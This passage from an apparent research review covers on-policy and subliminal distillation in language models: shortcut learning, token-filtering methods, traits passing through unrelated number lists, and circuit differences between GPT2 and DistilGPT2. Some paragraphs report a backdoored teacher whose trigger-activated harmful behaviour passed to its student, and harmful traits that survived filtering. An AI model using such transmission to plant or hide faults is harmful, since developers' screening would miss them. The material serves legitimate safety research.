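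In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees an outline of the solution. To interpret the teacher's corrections, the researchers took tokens where their predictions differed strongly and had the teacher continue from there. The continuations sometimes pointed out an error, but they also referred to the outline, which the student could not see. The researchers concluded that this guidance introduced shortcuts more than it corrected errors.

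Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, try to remove scores that have little to do with the prompt. They calculate each token's score, $A_t$, with and without the prompt, and leave the token out of training if its score is large but barely changes. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the average score on five mathematics tests rose from 28.5 to 30.4. With other models, the average rose from 50.5 to 54.0 on one set of visual tests and from 60.4 to 63.5 on another. Leaving out the same share of tokens at random gave little or no improvement on the two visual tests where they tried it.

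This filter would not catch a score that depends on "please". Removing the prompt removes both that word and the question, so the score changes a lot and looks well founded. To detect the dependence, a developer would have to remove only "please".

*CV-OPD* comes closer, because it adds a negative teacher that sees random parts of an image with no bearing on the answer, and trains the student to tell real evidence from irrelevant cues. But the method keeps only the examples that the student gets right at least once in several attempts. A student that always follows a cue fails every attempt at an example where the cue suggests the wrong answer, so this rule would discard the examples that the student most needs.

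The closest evidence on prompts that carry a cue comes from deliberate attacks. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the teacher had a hidden flaw that made it behave harmfully when the prompt contained a trigger. A student without the flaw learned the same behaviour from training on prompts with the trigger, even though it wrote its own text during training. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. The student was copying its teacher faithfully, so the experiment does not show what happens when a good teacher ignores the cue.

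None of these studies raises the shortcut rate to 100 per cent in a controlled way with a teacher that has mastered the hard task. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) plants a cue in artificial arithmetic, where the answer is easier to predict when one number takes any of three values. The trained models skipped steps more often when one of those values appeared, but the cue was missing from other prompts, and the models apparently had no teacher. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which used reinforcement learning, a cue planted in factual questions later triggered many unnecessary web searches on mathematics problems, while cues planted in mathematics problems had little effect on factual questions. During training, the model improved at the factual questions but hardly at the mathematics, so it may attach a cue only to a skill it is currently learning.

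The closest controlled test is still the one by Wu and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on parity, but that model took bit strings as input and gave a single answer. A direct test could put the word "please" in 0, 50, 99 and 100 per cent of the prompts, distil students with each of the three methods, and then test them on prompts where the word is placed at random.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

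The argument about shortcuts assumes that a student can learn something only if the teacher's outputs on the distillation data recognisably depend on it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted a language model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that did not fit a strict format and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way, including through written reasoning filtered to keep only correct and harmless text.

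The effect depended on a shared base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. The lists therefore seem to carry patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

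A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the outputs on the distillation data with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$, one small step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether this goes in the teacher's direction, take the dot product with $\Delta$:

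$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The weights that produce numbers also affect answers about animals. If the two models start from different weights, their derivatives differ, and the product of those derivatives can be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step.

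*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a follow-up from 2026, examines why the effect persists when the student sees only the tokens the teacher chose, without their probabilities. The student picks up the hidden preference mainly from divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect. Training only a single early layer still produced the effect, though rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

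An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that a student can learn a skill from teacher outputs unrelated to it. A small student learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any, and without the teacher's outputs for the digit classes. It had the same starting weights as the teacher and learned from the teacher's other outputs on unrelated inputs. A hard task might therefore pass to a student even when every prompt contains a shortcut. If a developer trains a teacher on the hard task and distils it into another copy of the same base model, the student may be pulled towards the teacher's weights before relying on the shortcut eliminates its training error.

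That pull is unlikely to help most students learn the harder task. Developers usually distil to get a smaller model, which cannot have all the same weights as its teacher. The theorem covers one small step, whereas learning parity or long division may take large changes over many steps. A preference for owls also requires only a slight change to a model already trained on text about owls. Once the shortcut lets the student match every output, no gradient remains to train it on anything else. None of these subliminal-learning experiments included a competing cue.

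The effect matters more when the teacher has a fault. A student that shares the teacher's base model may still learn the fault after every visible trace of it has been removed from the teacher's text. A teacher from another model family would be less likely to pass it on this way.

### Inside a distilled language model

Even a student that has learned the hard task may compute it differently from its teacher. Haskins and Adams compared the 12-layer language model GPT2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They disabled attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, one at a time and measured how much this lowered the model's score for the right number relative to the previous one.

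| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student depends more heavily on each head and seems to have fewer backups. Percentages exaggerate this contrast, however, because the student starts with a logit gap of 3.75 and the teacher with 6.12. Disabling the second head reduces the gap by similar amounts, about 2.5 in the teacher and 2.7 in the student. The difference is clearer for the head that detects the numbers, where the reductions are about 2.0 and 3.3.

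Some parts of the teacher had no counterpart in the student, including a head that detected repeated elements. One block in the student seemed to do the work of two in the teacher. The student also lacked a block that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number, so compression can remove harmful parts as well as backups. In two other teacher-student pairs, the student also depended more on single parts than the teacher did.

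Haskins and Adams also built a score for how closely a student's important parts match its teacher's. GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task, although their logit gaps differed by 2.20. BERT and its student DistilBERT performed more alike, with a difference of 0.88, but scored only 0.89, so similar performance is a poor guide to similar computation.

These results do not show that distillation makes students rely on shortcuts. Haskins and Adams did not plant a shortcut cue, and without a comparison to models of the same size trained from scratch, it is hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of a smaller network. DistilGPT2 could still continue the sequences, using a shorter computation than its teacher. Haskins and Adams expect such students to cope less well with unfamiliar inputs, but disabling a head does not test this directly.
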